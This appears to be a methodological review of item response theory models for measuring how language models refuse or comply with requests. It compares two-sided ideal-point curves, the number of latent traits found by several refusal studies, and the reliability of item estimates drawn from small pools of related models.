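Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u. To succeed, a model's trait position must be above the lower limit and below the upper one. One logistic function rises as θ passes the lower limit, another falls as θ passes the upper limit, and their product is high only in between:

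P = σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Suppose someone asks how thieves copy hotel key cards, and the right reply explains the weakness and how to guard against it but leaves out instructions a thief could follow. The request has limits of −1 and 2 on the compliance trait and a discrimination of 1. Models below −1 will usually refuse, and models above 2 will usually give the instructions.

At the midpoint, 0.5, each factor is σ(1.5), or 0.82, so the product is only 0.67. Even a model with exactly the right amount of compliance would fail a third of the time, and more often if the limits were closer together. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reject this implication, arguing that a narrow range means few trait positions lead to success, not that the best position often leads to failure.

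Dividing the product by its peak value brings the midpoint up to 1, but it also raises the probability at each limit from 0.48 to 0.71. They want a limit to keep the meaning that difficulty has in the 2PL, where the probability is one half. So they also make the curve steeper when the range is narrow. With r as half the distance between the limits, the final formula is

P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)², where a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

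In the example, r is 1.5 and a′ is 1.95.

| Model's position (θ) | Usual reply | Plain product | Divided by its peak | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Refuses | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| −1 | Refuses or answers in part | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | Answers in part | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Answers in part or in full | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Answers in full | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

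When a is 1, the final formula always gives a probability between 0.50 and 0.57 at the limits.

The 2PL is the special case in which the upper limit b_u goes to infinity. The second factor then goes to 1. The half-width r also goes to infinity, so a′ returns to a and the divisor goes to 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the 2PL with difficulty b_l, which would suit a harmless request because no model can be too willing to answer one. Removing the lower limit instead leaves σ(a(b_u − θ)), which falls as θ increases and would suit a plainly harmful request.

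The two-sided curve gives the models at −2 and 3 in the table the same probability of success, so a wrong reply does not show whether a model is too strict or too lax. Telling them apart requires other items. For example, a harmless request with a discrimination of 1 and a lower limit of −2 would separate these two models, because they would answer it with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99.

### The experiments

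Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They did not test refusal of harmful requests, so their results support the view that compliance has a right amount only by analogy. Ultracrepidarianism is the closest of the four to compliance, because a model low in it withholds answers, but it does so because it lacks knowledge, not to prevent harm.

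They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model and made them easy, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect bias. In one, a buyer who wants a fuel-efficient car chooses between a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. GPT-4.1 set the limits for this question at −2 and 2, on a scale from −3 to 3.

The team then tested ten open-weight models from six families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered both without special instructions and under each of seven system prompts. Three prompts pushed it towards each pole, at different strengths, and the seventh told it to have no systematic preference. The prompt for strong risk aversion, for example, told the model to choose the safe option unless the risky one had more than twice its expected value or the safe one meant a significant loss.

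The team held the item limits fixed and found the θ that made each set of answers most likely. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimates correlated at 0.90 or more with the level specified in the prompt. Extraversion accounted for only four of those 37. The method can therefore usually detect a bias that a prompt spells out, which is much easier than measuring the smaller differences that training produces between models.

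Some of the failures may come from the ambiguity of the two-sided curve. When the prompt demanded extreme introversion, the estimates were 2.74 for the Nemotron model and 3.16 for one Qwen 3 model, both near the extravert end. These models may have misunderstood the prompt. But a model that answers nearly every question wrongly could lie beyond either end of the scale, and right-or-wrong scoring cannot distinguish the two. The wrong options it chose would have shown which end it was.

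The team also tested whether annotated limits help predict success on other tasks. They used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, and nine models prompted to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident. For each model and prompt, they trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to predict which questions the model would get right. Given only the abilities each question demanded, the classifiers ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 67.6% of the time on average. Adding the limits for ultracrepidarianism raised this to 69.4%.

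They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT, this time adding limits for three propensities. The gain was 1.9 percentage points when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, and 10 of the 12 models showed a gain. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was a negligible 0.15 points.

So the limits contain some useful information about the questions. But these results do not test the two-sided curve, because a random forest can learn a relationship of any shape, and the team did not report how well a rising curve would have predicted the same answers. The best support for using two limits is that, on the 360 questions, the classifier did better with both limits than with their midpoint alone in all six versions of the test, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The midpoint can be zero both for a question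 that only an unbiased model gets right and for a question to which the bias is irrelevant, but the two questions have different limits.

### Inferred difficulty and annotated limits

The refusal studies infer a prompt's difficulty from the replies of many models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead give a language model the question and a rubric that describes seven levels of the propensity. Starting from zero, the model predicts whether an agent at −1 would choose the right option more often than not, then an agent at −2, and so on until the answer is no. It then repeats the process upwards from zero. The scale of the resulting limits does not depend on which models anyone has tested, so a researcher can measure a single model or assign limits to a prompt that no model has answered.

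Voudouris and colleagues consider this independence essential. A high inferred difficulty means only that many models failed the item, and it can change when stronger models join the pool, even though a model's dispositions do not depend on which other models researchers tested. It also does not explain what made the item difficult. The objection is only partly convincing. Predictions stay the same if a new pool only shifts or stretches the scale. But if the new pool changes the order of the prompts, difficulty does depend on the kind of model, and a single set of values is misleading.

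Annotation also has a drawback for refusal. To set an upper limit for the key-card question, the annotator has to decide how much detail is too much, and developers disagree about that. Inferring difficulty from whether models complied requires no such decision. The two methods can also be combined. Voudouris and colleagues mention the linear logistic test model, a form of IRT that explains difficulty by features of the item, which for refusal might include how openly the user states a harmful purpose.

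In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a larger collection, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). It provides rubrics and 8,376 questions for 28 propensities, from altruism to need for power. The list includes neither compliance nor refusal. The closest propensities are agreeableness and conformity, and conformity has the fewest questions, with 48.

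GPT-4o wrote each question with an intended range, and GPT-5.1 then annotated the question without seeing that range. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. An error of one level can substantially change a prediction. If an annotator put the lower limit of the key-card request at 0 instead of −1, the predicted chance of success for a model at −0.5 would fall from 0.80 to 0.23.

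The battery can't yet show whether propensities need a two-sided curve. Every intended range, such as −2 to 3 or −3 to 1, extends to one end of the scale, so only one limit of each question matters for most models. An ordinary rising or falling curve might describe the answers just as well. Romero and colleagues also did not estimate any model's position on the 28 propensities.

### One rising curve under different scoring

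Defenders of the ordinary curve can reply that the peak comes from scoring whether the model's reply was right, and that it disappears if a researcher records only whether the model complied. The model correctly refuses a harmful request whose upper limit is b_u with probability σ(a(b_u − θ)), so it complies with probability σ(a(θ − b_u)), which rises with θ. It complies with a harmless request with probability σ(a(θ − b_l)), which also rises with θ. A single 2PL with positive discriminations therefore covers both kinds of prompt and predicts the same replies as the two-sided model. The negative correlation between OR-Bench-Hard and tests of harmful requests is equally consistent with both models.

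Because of this equivalence, evidence against a single trait is also evidence against both curves. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmful and harmless prompts. If one compliance trait governed all the replies, the models that refused more harmless prompts should have produced less unsafe content, but the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata's rates were 40.7% and 11.7%.

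With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted unsafe content rather than compliance, so a model that engaged with a hateful prompt but said nothing harmful counted as safe. Still, the result doesn't support a single trait, whichever curve describes it.

Recording only "complied" or "refused" leaves no place for the right reply to a request that deserves a partial answer. Defenders of the ordinary curve can instead record three ordered outcomes: refusal, partial answer and full answer. Andrich (1995) used three ordered outcomes to build a model of attitudes in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences*. One statement in the study was "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not." Strong opponents and strong supporters both disagree with it,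 for opposite reasons. Psychologists use ideal-point models, also known as unfolding models, for such statements because people agree most when their position is close to the statement's.

Andrich starts from an ordinary Rasch model with three ordered responses. Applied to refusal, let x be the model's distance from the midpoint of the range, and let λ be half the width of the range. The three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions 1 (refusal), e^(x + λ) (partial answer) and e^(2x) (full answer), which gives

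P(partial answer) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^x + e^(−x)).

As compliance rises, refusal becomes steadily less likely and a full answer steadily more likely, while the chance of a partial answer rises and then falls. Counting both refusals and full answers as wrong turns this model into a two-sided curve. The curve is almost the same as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' plain product, which only adds e^(−λ) to the denominator when a is 1. For the key-card request, the curve's maximum is 0.69 and the product's is 0.67. The success rate can therefore peak even if the tendency to help only ever rises, and merging the two kinds of error hides whether a language model refused or answered too fully.

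The merged scores also mislead if someone fits a rising curve to them. *pumBayes* (2025), which describes software for analysing votes, warns that models with rising curves can make extreme legislators look like centrists when the true curves are not monotonic. On a refusal benchmark, very strict and very lax models could similarly end up close together because they fail the same requests.

The final formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues goes beyond the three-outcome model by assuming that a model at the midpoint always succeeds, which seems optimistic for ambiguous requests. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, found that small changes in wording could turn a safe reply to such a request into an unsafe one. The formula also assumes that the chance of success falls equally steeply on both sides of the midpoint. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026)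 criticises the same assumption in an older ideal-point model as unlikely to hold in practice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allow for different slopes but use a shared one.

### Data that could decide between the curves

Models give few partial answers on existing refusal benchmarks. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that an unmodified model partly refused 2.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, while a version with added safety training partly refused 9.7%. Such replies may become more common as developers change their training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where an earlier model would have refused outright.

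Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to providing the necessary data. It contains 115 sets of prompts, each presenting the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. The team tested 20 models and graded each reply separately for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harm (0 to 3).

A researcher could use the benign and malicious prompts to estimate each model's compliance, then examine replies to the ambiguous ones. If compliance has a right amount, the more compliant models should give more right replies among the strict half of the pool and fewer among the lax half. The pool would need models on both sides of the right range to show both the rise and the fall. The amount of help should rise steadily with compliance across the whole pool. If both patterns appeared, the three-outcome model would explain them, and the two-sided curve would summarize its right and wrong replies.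 If the amount of help did not rise steadily, a single compliance trait would be inadequate under either curve.

Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that doing well on ambiguous requests may instead be partly a skill. The researchers scored each reply by its helpfulness, with zero for anything unsafe. On the ambiguous prompts, GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.63, and the small model Qwen3 4B had the lowest, 0.27. The kind of help also mattered. Vague, high-level answers about the risky topic were often unsafe, while replies that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help were much less likely to be. A scale from refusal to full compliance doesn't obviously capture that difference. A model has to recognise which information would be dangerous, and getting better at this should always help.

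## Why the studies find different numbers of traits

Zhang and colleagues concluded that one trait is enough to describe how models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues concluded that one is too few, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concluded that safety benchmarks measure at least two. The three teams used different prompts, models and tests, and each of these choices affects how many traits a study finds.

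| | Zhang and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 315 harmful requests in ten languages | 398 HarmBench prompts, 100 of them about copyright | 5,067 items from eight benchmarks, including harmless requests and truthfulness questions |
| Models | 61 configurations of 16 commercial models | 81 open and closed models | 134 open and closed models |
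| Replies per prompt | Ten | One | One |
| Scoring | Safe if one judge gives 4 or 5 out of 5 | Safe if two judges give full marks | Each benchmark's own judge and criteria |
| Main criterion | First eigenvalue more than 3 times the second | Held-out log-loss | CFI and parallel analysis, with held-out likelihood as a check |
| Answer | One | More than one, preferably three | At least two, preferably three |

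### The criterion

There is no universally accepted rule for counting factors. Slocum's *Assessing unidimensionality of psychological scales* lists the eigenvalue ratio, parallel analysis and RMSEA among the methods in use. The eigenvalue ratio is the easiest to calculate, but it is poor at distinguishing a single trait from two related ones.

Suppose a benchmark has two equally large groups of prompts, each group perfectly measures its own trait, and the traits correlate at r. The first eigenvalue is proportional to 1 + r and the second to 1 − r, so their ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r). At r = 0.785, Stewart and colleagues' estimate for direct and contextual refusal, the ratio is 8.3. Even at r = 0.5, where the traits share only a quarter of their variance, the ratio is 3, which is Zhang and colleagues' cutoff. Their ratio of 7.37 for MultiJail therefore does not prove that there is a single trait.

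Noise makes the ratio even harder to interpret. If part of each column's variation comes from neither trait, that part adds the same amount to both eigenvalues and lowers their ratio. The table shows this effect for 18 columns, the number of harm categories in MultiJail, split into two groups of nine.

| Share of each column's variance due to its trait | One trait | Two traits correlated at 0.785 | Two traits correlated at 0.5 |
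|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 28 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

One trait measured by noisy columns gives nearly the same ratio (8.7) as two traits measured without noise (8.3). This kind of noise matters less with hundreds of columns, because only the traits' contribution to the eigenvalues grows with the number of columns.

Zhang and colleagues' cutoff could allow a one-trait model for HarmBench, even though three traits clearly predict better there. If the benchmark's direct, contextual and copyright prompts measured three traits with the correlations that Stewart and colleagues estimated, the ratio would be about 4.4 without noise, which passes the cutoff. So the two teams could have disagreed even if they had analysed the same replies.

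Held-out prediction is more sensitive because it uses the details of every reply. A model that is slightly stricter about contextual requests than about direct ones will differ a little from the one-trait forecast on many prompts, and these small errors add up. Stewart and colleagues used this method to detect the small difference between direct and contextual requests that remained when copyright requests were left out. Zhang and colleagues have published the models' replies, so someone could run the same comparison on MultiJail. If two traits predicted held-out replies no better than one, the case for a single trait would be much stronger than the eigenvalue ratio makes it.

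Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, measured how often four statistics detect a second trait in the same data. They gave 29 models 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and asked whether its subject areas measure separate abilities. They then simulated datasets of the same size with a known number of abilities. When two abilities correlated at 0.8, the most sensitive statistic detected that they were separate in 79% of datasets and the least sensitive in 21%. At a correlation of 0.9, these figures fell to 37% and 9%. On the real data, only one of the four statistics detected separate abilities.

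The simulations also provided a baseline for each statistic. When Sharma and colleagues estimated ability separately in four subject areas, the lowest correlation with overall ability was 0.81. Simulated models with a single ability gave an average of 0.82 for the same statistic, so the 0.81 is little evidence that the area measures a separate ability.

A baseline of this kind might change the interpretation of Zhang and colleagues' check for leftover correlations, which were only 0.21 standard deviations higher within harm categories than between them. In Sharma and colleagues' one-ability simulations, a similar difference exceeded 0.047 only 5% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different prompts, models and calculations, but it shows how a difference that looks negligible can be significant against a one-trait baseline.

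In *Critical Eigenvalue Sizes (Variances) in Standardized Residual Principal Components Analysis (PCA)*, Raîche recommends comparing eigenvalues with a simulated baseline instead of a fixed cutoff. Stewart and colleagues used a simulated baseline, but their simulated replies depended on no trait. A test of whether a second trait is necessary should use simulated replies that depend on one trait.

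Item-level eigenvalues can also suggest far too many dimensions. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) summarise them as an effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 1 when one eigenvalue holds all the variance and k when k eigenvalues share it equally. This number is 29 for BigCodeBench, a programming test, but only about eight components exceeded what shuffled data produced, and only two or three were reliably reproducible. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied parallel analysis to individual items, it allowed up to 22 components, but held-out likelihood improved little after the third dimension. They treat 22 as an overcount, which is common when a study has far more items than models.

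### The prompts

Copyright requests can show differences in what models have memorised, harmless requests in how well they recognise that a request is harmless, and truthfulness questions in how much they know. An analysis can't find a truthfulness trait, for example, if the benchmark doesn't test truthfulness. MultiJail consists mainly of harmful requests, so Zhang and colleagues' models had fewer ways to differ on it.

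The number of prompts that measure each trait also affects how many traits a study finds. Suppose that 400 prompts measure two traits that correlate at 0.5, again without noise. If each trait has 200 prompts, the eigenvalue ratio is 3.0. If one trait has 300 prompts and the other 100, the ratio is 4.9. At 380 and 20, it is 26, and a study using a ratio rule would find one dominant trait, although the correlation between the two traits is still 0.5. HarmBench has a large block of copyright prompts, which makes the trait they measure easy to find.

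Adding topics to a test doesn't necessarily add traits. Sha and Zhao found that a test of how well models call software functions had only 1.5 effective dimensions, despite its 20 categories. In BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that used a single software library had about 18 effective dimensions, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had about 19. The variety came mainly from the tasks' logic. Similarly, dividing HarmBench into seven harm domains gave hardly better predictions than dividing it into direct, contextual and copyright requests.

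Questions on a single subject may also measure more than one trait. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the first eigenvalue stood out more clearly for questions on high school psychology than for those on abstract algebra.

The teams also combined prompts differently before counting traits. Zhang and colleagues compared harm categories, Stewart and colleagues compared individual prompts, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly compared whole benchmarks. Combining prompts can change the count in either direction. In the function-calling test, the second component explained 26% of the variance between categories but 5% between individual questions. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, had 6.8 effective dimensions when Sha and Zhao analysed individual questions but 1.1 when they analysed its 14 subjects. MultiJail's categories and its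 individual prompts may therefore give different numbers of traits.

### Noise in single replies

A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with models that differed on one known trait. With one reply per prompt, the first component explained 24% of the variance. Averaging more replies reduced the random variation, so the first component explained 73% with ten replies per prompt and more than 85% with thirty, even though the trait was the same.

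A simple formula gives nearly the same figures. If the trait accounts for a share h of the variance in single replies, averaging k replies divides the random part by k and raises the trait's share to

h / (h + (1 − h)/k).

With h = 0.24, this gives 76% for ten replies and 90% for thirty.

If researchers collected only one reply per prompt, a first component that explains only a quarter of the variance is therefore no evidence of several traits. This affects comparisons between studies and Zhang and colleagues' own comparison of two benchmarks. They gave each MultiJail prompt ten times but each XSafety prompt only once, so extra noise may partly explain why the eigenvalue ratio fell from 7.37 on MultiJail to 3.31 on XSafety. The effect may be small, because averaging over all the prompts in a category also removes noise.

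The simulation probably exaggerates the problem for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who set sampling randomness to zero. When they retested some of the models, the typical model's score changed on 2.8% of the repeated Do-Not-Answer items. The figure for TruthfulQA was 25%, because a small change in a reply's wording could push it across the cutoff on the similarity measure used for scoring. Even on TruthfulQA, each model's estimate uses hundreds of items, so much of this noise cancels out.

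The noise that remains pulls correlations towards zero, which can make two benchmarks look more distinct than they are. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this. If the estimates for HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard each had a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of −0.72 would become −0.80, still well short of −1. The correlation of 0.01 between strictness and truthfulness would stay weak after any plausible correction.

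Noise also shouldn't create extra traits that predict hidden replies. A flexible statistical model can fit a second trait to chance patterns, for example if three language models happened to refuse the same ten prompts. But if the noise in each reply is independent, these patterns don't help predict the hidden replies, and the extra trait will make the forecasts slightly worse. Random replies therefore can't easily explain why forecasts improved in all of Stewart and colleagues' splits.

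Systematic errors, however, can look like a trait. If a judge misreads one developer's style of refusal whenever the prompt is long, the visible replies will help predict the hidden ones. Holding out whole models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the judge may misread the held-out models in the same way. Repeating the fit with scores from a different judge would be a better check.

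### The range of models

A pool that includes both very lax and very strict models makes a general trait look stronger. Suppose half the models are strict and half are lax, and within each half, strictness about direct requests and strictness about copyright correlate at only 0.3. If the halves' averages differ by two within-half standard deviations on both traits, the correlation across the whole pool is 0.65. If they differ by four, it is 0.86. In the second case, two equally large groups of prompts could give an eigenvalue ratio above 13 across the whole pool but below 2 among the strict models alone.

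In Sha and Zhao's study, the choice of models reversed the sign of a correlation. Scores on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories correlated at about 0.50 across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but at −0.64 among 188 better-known models. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which accounts for much of the positive correlation in the full pool. Size doesn't fully explain the reversal, though, because the correlation among the 188 models was still −0.63 after Sha and Zhao controlled for it. They suggest that differences in training or in the selection of these models also played a part.

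The range of models doesn't easily explain why the refusal studies disagree. Stewart and colleagues combined closed models with much laxer open ones, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included models with from one billion to about a trillion parameters. Both teams found more than one trait even though such wide pools should favour a single general one, which makes their evidence for further traits more convincing. Zhang and colleagues' pool was narrower in most respects, but its unusually lax Grok configurations could have had the same effect as a wide pool.

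A varied pool of models can also add traits. Small models sometimes misunderstand a long scenario or mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, and leading commercial models rarely do. Including small models can therefore reveal extra traits, even if those traits hardly distinguish the models that most people use. Analysing the commercial models separately would show whether the extra traits matter for them, provided that the prompts were hard enough for their replies to differ.

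### When a second trait matters

With enough data, researchers will nearly always find a second dimension. *unidim*, an article on how to assess how close a test comes to measuring a single factor, notes that no test with more than three items can be truly unidimensional. In practice, the second dimension matters if ignoring it changes a conclusion.

For rankings, the answer depends mostly on the correlation between the traits. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at r, no average of them with positive weights can correlate with both above √((1 + r)/2), a limit that equal weights reach. The table applies this limit to pairs of measures from the refusal studies. Its last column gives the share of model pairs that the two measures would rank in opposite orders, which is arccos(r)/π if the scores are normally distributed.

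| Two measures | Correlation | Highest correlation of an average with both | Model pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 0.97 | 15% |
| Direct and contextual refusal | 0.785 | 0.94 | 21% |
| Direct and copyright refusal | 0.451 | 0.85 | 35% |
| Strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 0.71 | 50% |
| HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard | About −0.72 | 0.37 | 76% |

A single score for direct and contextual refusal is enough to separate the strictest models from the laxest. Most of the 21% of model pairs that change order have similar scores. A company choosing between two such models should consider the kind of request it expects. A single score works less well when it also covers copyright, because a model can be well above average on one trait and below average on the other.

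Ignoring the extra traits affected Stewart and colleagues' comparison of developers, since most of the differences they found with a single refusal score disappeared when they used three. It would probably have less effect on Zhang and colleagues' comparison of languages, because every language has the same mixture of prompts. It would matter more for their claim about a shared mechanism, which they inferred directly from the number of factors.

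The problem in the last row of the table is different because the two benchmarks score compliance in opposite directions. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores would change the correlation to 0.72 and raise the limit for an average from 0.37 to 0.93. That average would measure strictness well, but answering harmless requests would no longer raise a model's score.

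## Whether the data can support the estimates

The arguments about the number of traits assume that the fitted values are accurate, but this is doubtful for the values that describe prompts. A human test usually has tens of questions and thousands of candidates. The refusal studies have hundreds or thousands of prompts and at most a couple of hundred models, many of them related, so each prompt's values are estimated from relatively few models. Estimates of a model's overall strictness are more reliable because each one uses hundreds of replies, but they are still affected by any errors in how the researchers recorded refusals.

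### Few models and many prompts

A study estimates each prompt's difficulty from the replies in a single column of the matrix. In the Rasch model, if we knew every model's trait position exactly, the standard error of a difficulty estimate (its typical error due to chance) would be

1 / √(Σ P(1 − P)),

where P is a model's probability of refusing the prompt and the sum runs over the models. The table assumes one reply per model and the same P for every model.

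| Models | Standard error if P = 0.50 | Standard error if P = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 81 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 134 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

An error of 0.44 with 81 models, the size of Stewart and colleagues' pool, changes the predicted odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.5. Real errors will be larger, because the study must also estimate the trait positions and, in a 2PL, the discriminations.

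Adding prompts doesn't solve this. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more questions made estimates of model ability more accurate but did little for estimates of difficulty and discrimination, which improved only with more models. In the simulations of *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, errors in the item estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. Stewart and colleagues would need 324 models instead of 81 to do this.

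Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well common estimation methods work on such data. They simulated response matrices under three IRT models, using item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. They then compared marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference, a neural network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values, across 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them gave unreliable item values and model rankings when the pool of models was small or its abilities were not normally distributed. Real pools may well have both problems, since models from one developer tend to cluster.

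This warning applies to Stewart and colleagues, who used variational inference on 81 models. Their software, py-irt, also estimated values much less accurately than the alternatives in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. This inaccuracy may help explain why their one-trait 2PL fit poorly.

Marginal maximum likelihood can also fail. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it without priors, the 2PL and more complex models reached the iteration limit on most benchmarks. On several benchmarks, adding a ceiling to a model with a floor made the fit worse. That can't happen at the true maximum, because the model without the ceiling is a special case of the model with it.

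### Discriminations that grow without limit

The most unstable estimates come from prompts that split the models perfectly. Suppose four models have trait positions of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and that the two laxer models comply with a prompt while the two stricter ones refuse. If the prompt's difficulty is 0, the probability of all four replies is 0.26 at a discrimination of 1, 0.77 at 4 and 0.9999 at 20. A steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination has no best value. The difficulty is also uncertain, because a very steep curve fits almost equally well at any difficulty between the positions of the two middle models.

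A perfect split can easily occur by chance, especially on a prompt that nearly every model refuses. The split is perfect if only one model complies and that model happens to be the most lax in the pool.

A prior stops the growth by giving very large discriminations low probability. In the example, increasing the discrimination from 4 to infinity raises the log-likelihood by only 0.26, so the penalty from even a weak prior can outweigh the gain.

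Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their priors by randomly dividing the models in half and fitting each half separately. They selected the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The priors raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench.

Some loss of discrimination is inevitable, because choosing the highest of several hundred estimates favours prompts whose estimates were inflated by chance. For a model near the prompt's difficulty, the information from a reply grows with the square of the discrimination, so a prompt that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides only about 46% of the expected information.

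Better retention doesn't prove that the estimates are more accurate. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would give perfect retention, but the discriminations would contain no information about the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly corrected extreme values.

When discrimination is very low, a small change in it can greatly change the estimated difficulty. Fitting programs often estimate a slope and an intercept, then calculate difficulty as minus the intercept divided by the slope. With an intercept of 0.5, a slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of −10 and a slope of 0.02 gives −25, although both curves are nearly flat and make similar predictions. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions had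 a fitted discrimination of exactly zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined. Harmless prompts could have this problem when a researcher scores them by reward and pools them with harmful ones, because a 2PL that allows only positive discriminations pushes the harmless prompts' discriminations towards zero.

### Related models

The usual standard errors assume that models are independent. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their pool are not, because models from one developer share training methods. The pool also contains five models twice, under different settings. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1 with its reasoning shown and hidden, and two IBM Granite models with and without a separate safety filter.

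Two models with the same strictness aren't a problem in themselves, because the trait estimate accounts for that similarity. The problem is similarity that the trait doesn't explain, such as a whole family complying with the same unusual prompt. If the leftover correlation between models in a family is r and each family has m models, the variance of an estimate based on all the models grows by a factor of about

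1 + (m − 1)r.

If the models come in families of eight, with a leftover correlation of 0.2 within each family, the sampling variance is 2.4 times what it would be for independent models. Eighty-one models would then provide about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the true standard errors would be about 55% larger than the reported ones.

Model families have their own response patterns. When *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* plotted ability against average score for questions on government and politics, models derived from Mistral mostly fell on a separate curve. Their ability estimates differed from those of other models with similar average scores because they did well on different questions.

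Stewart and colleagues accept that dependence among related models may also have inflated the number of prompts on which developers seemed to differ. They set their threshold using replies simulated from the fitted IRT model, in which related models shared no habits beyond their trait positions. In the real data, a habit that Anthropic's models inherited from a common ancestor could be counted as 11 separate pieces of evidence.

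The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' split-half test may look better than they should because some of the models are closely related. The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family and two listings of GPT-4o mini. A random split will usually put close relatives in both halves, so a prompt's discrimination can hold up because the same families appear in both. Assigning all of a developer's models to the same half would be a stricter test.

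Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reduced the similarity among their models by keeping no two whose correct and incorrect answers correlated at 0.8 or more, which left 114 models. This filter removes near-copies, but models from the same family can still resemble each other more weakly. It may also remove unrelated models, because two models' answers will correlate when some questions are much harder than others.

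Nobody has settled how best to handle small groups of related models. Stewart and colleagues cite *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026), in which Preston Botter, a member of their team, describes eight open problems. They cite it partly to explain why they didn't use the judges' full five-point scale. Using the full scale would require estimating several thresholds per prompt from the same few models. Even if the resulting model predicted well, that alone would not show that the thresholds were right. They also cite it on comparisons between developers, because 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models may be too few to estimate item values separately for each group.

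### Pools that go out of date

Difficulty and discrimination describe how prompts behave in a particular pool of models. Newer models might change the prompts' order of difficulty as well as shift the scale. For example, a developer could train a model on a published benchmark's prompts, making it more likely to refuse them but no stricter about similar requests. Training models to give safe partial answers could also change which prompts a judge marks as refused.

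The pools of models are already dated. The newest models in Stewart and colleagues' pool include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Zhang and colleagues mostly used small models from 2024 and 2025. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included more recent ones, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, but only six Claude models, three of which lacked the data for the cross-benchmark analyses. None of the three pools includes a model from the Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. Researchers could test whether item values carry over to newer models by fitting them on older models and predicting the newer models' replies, instead of holding out models at random.

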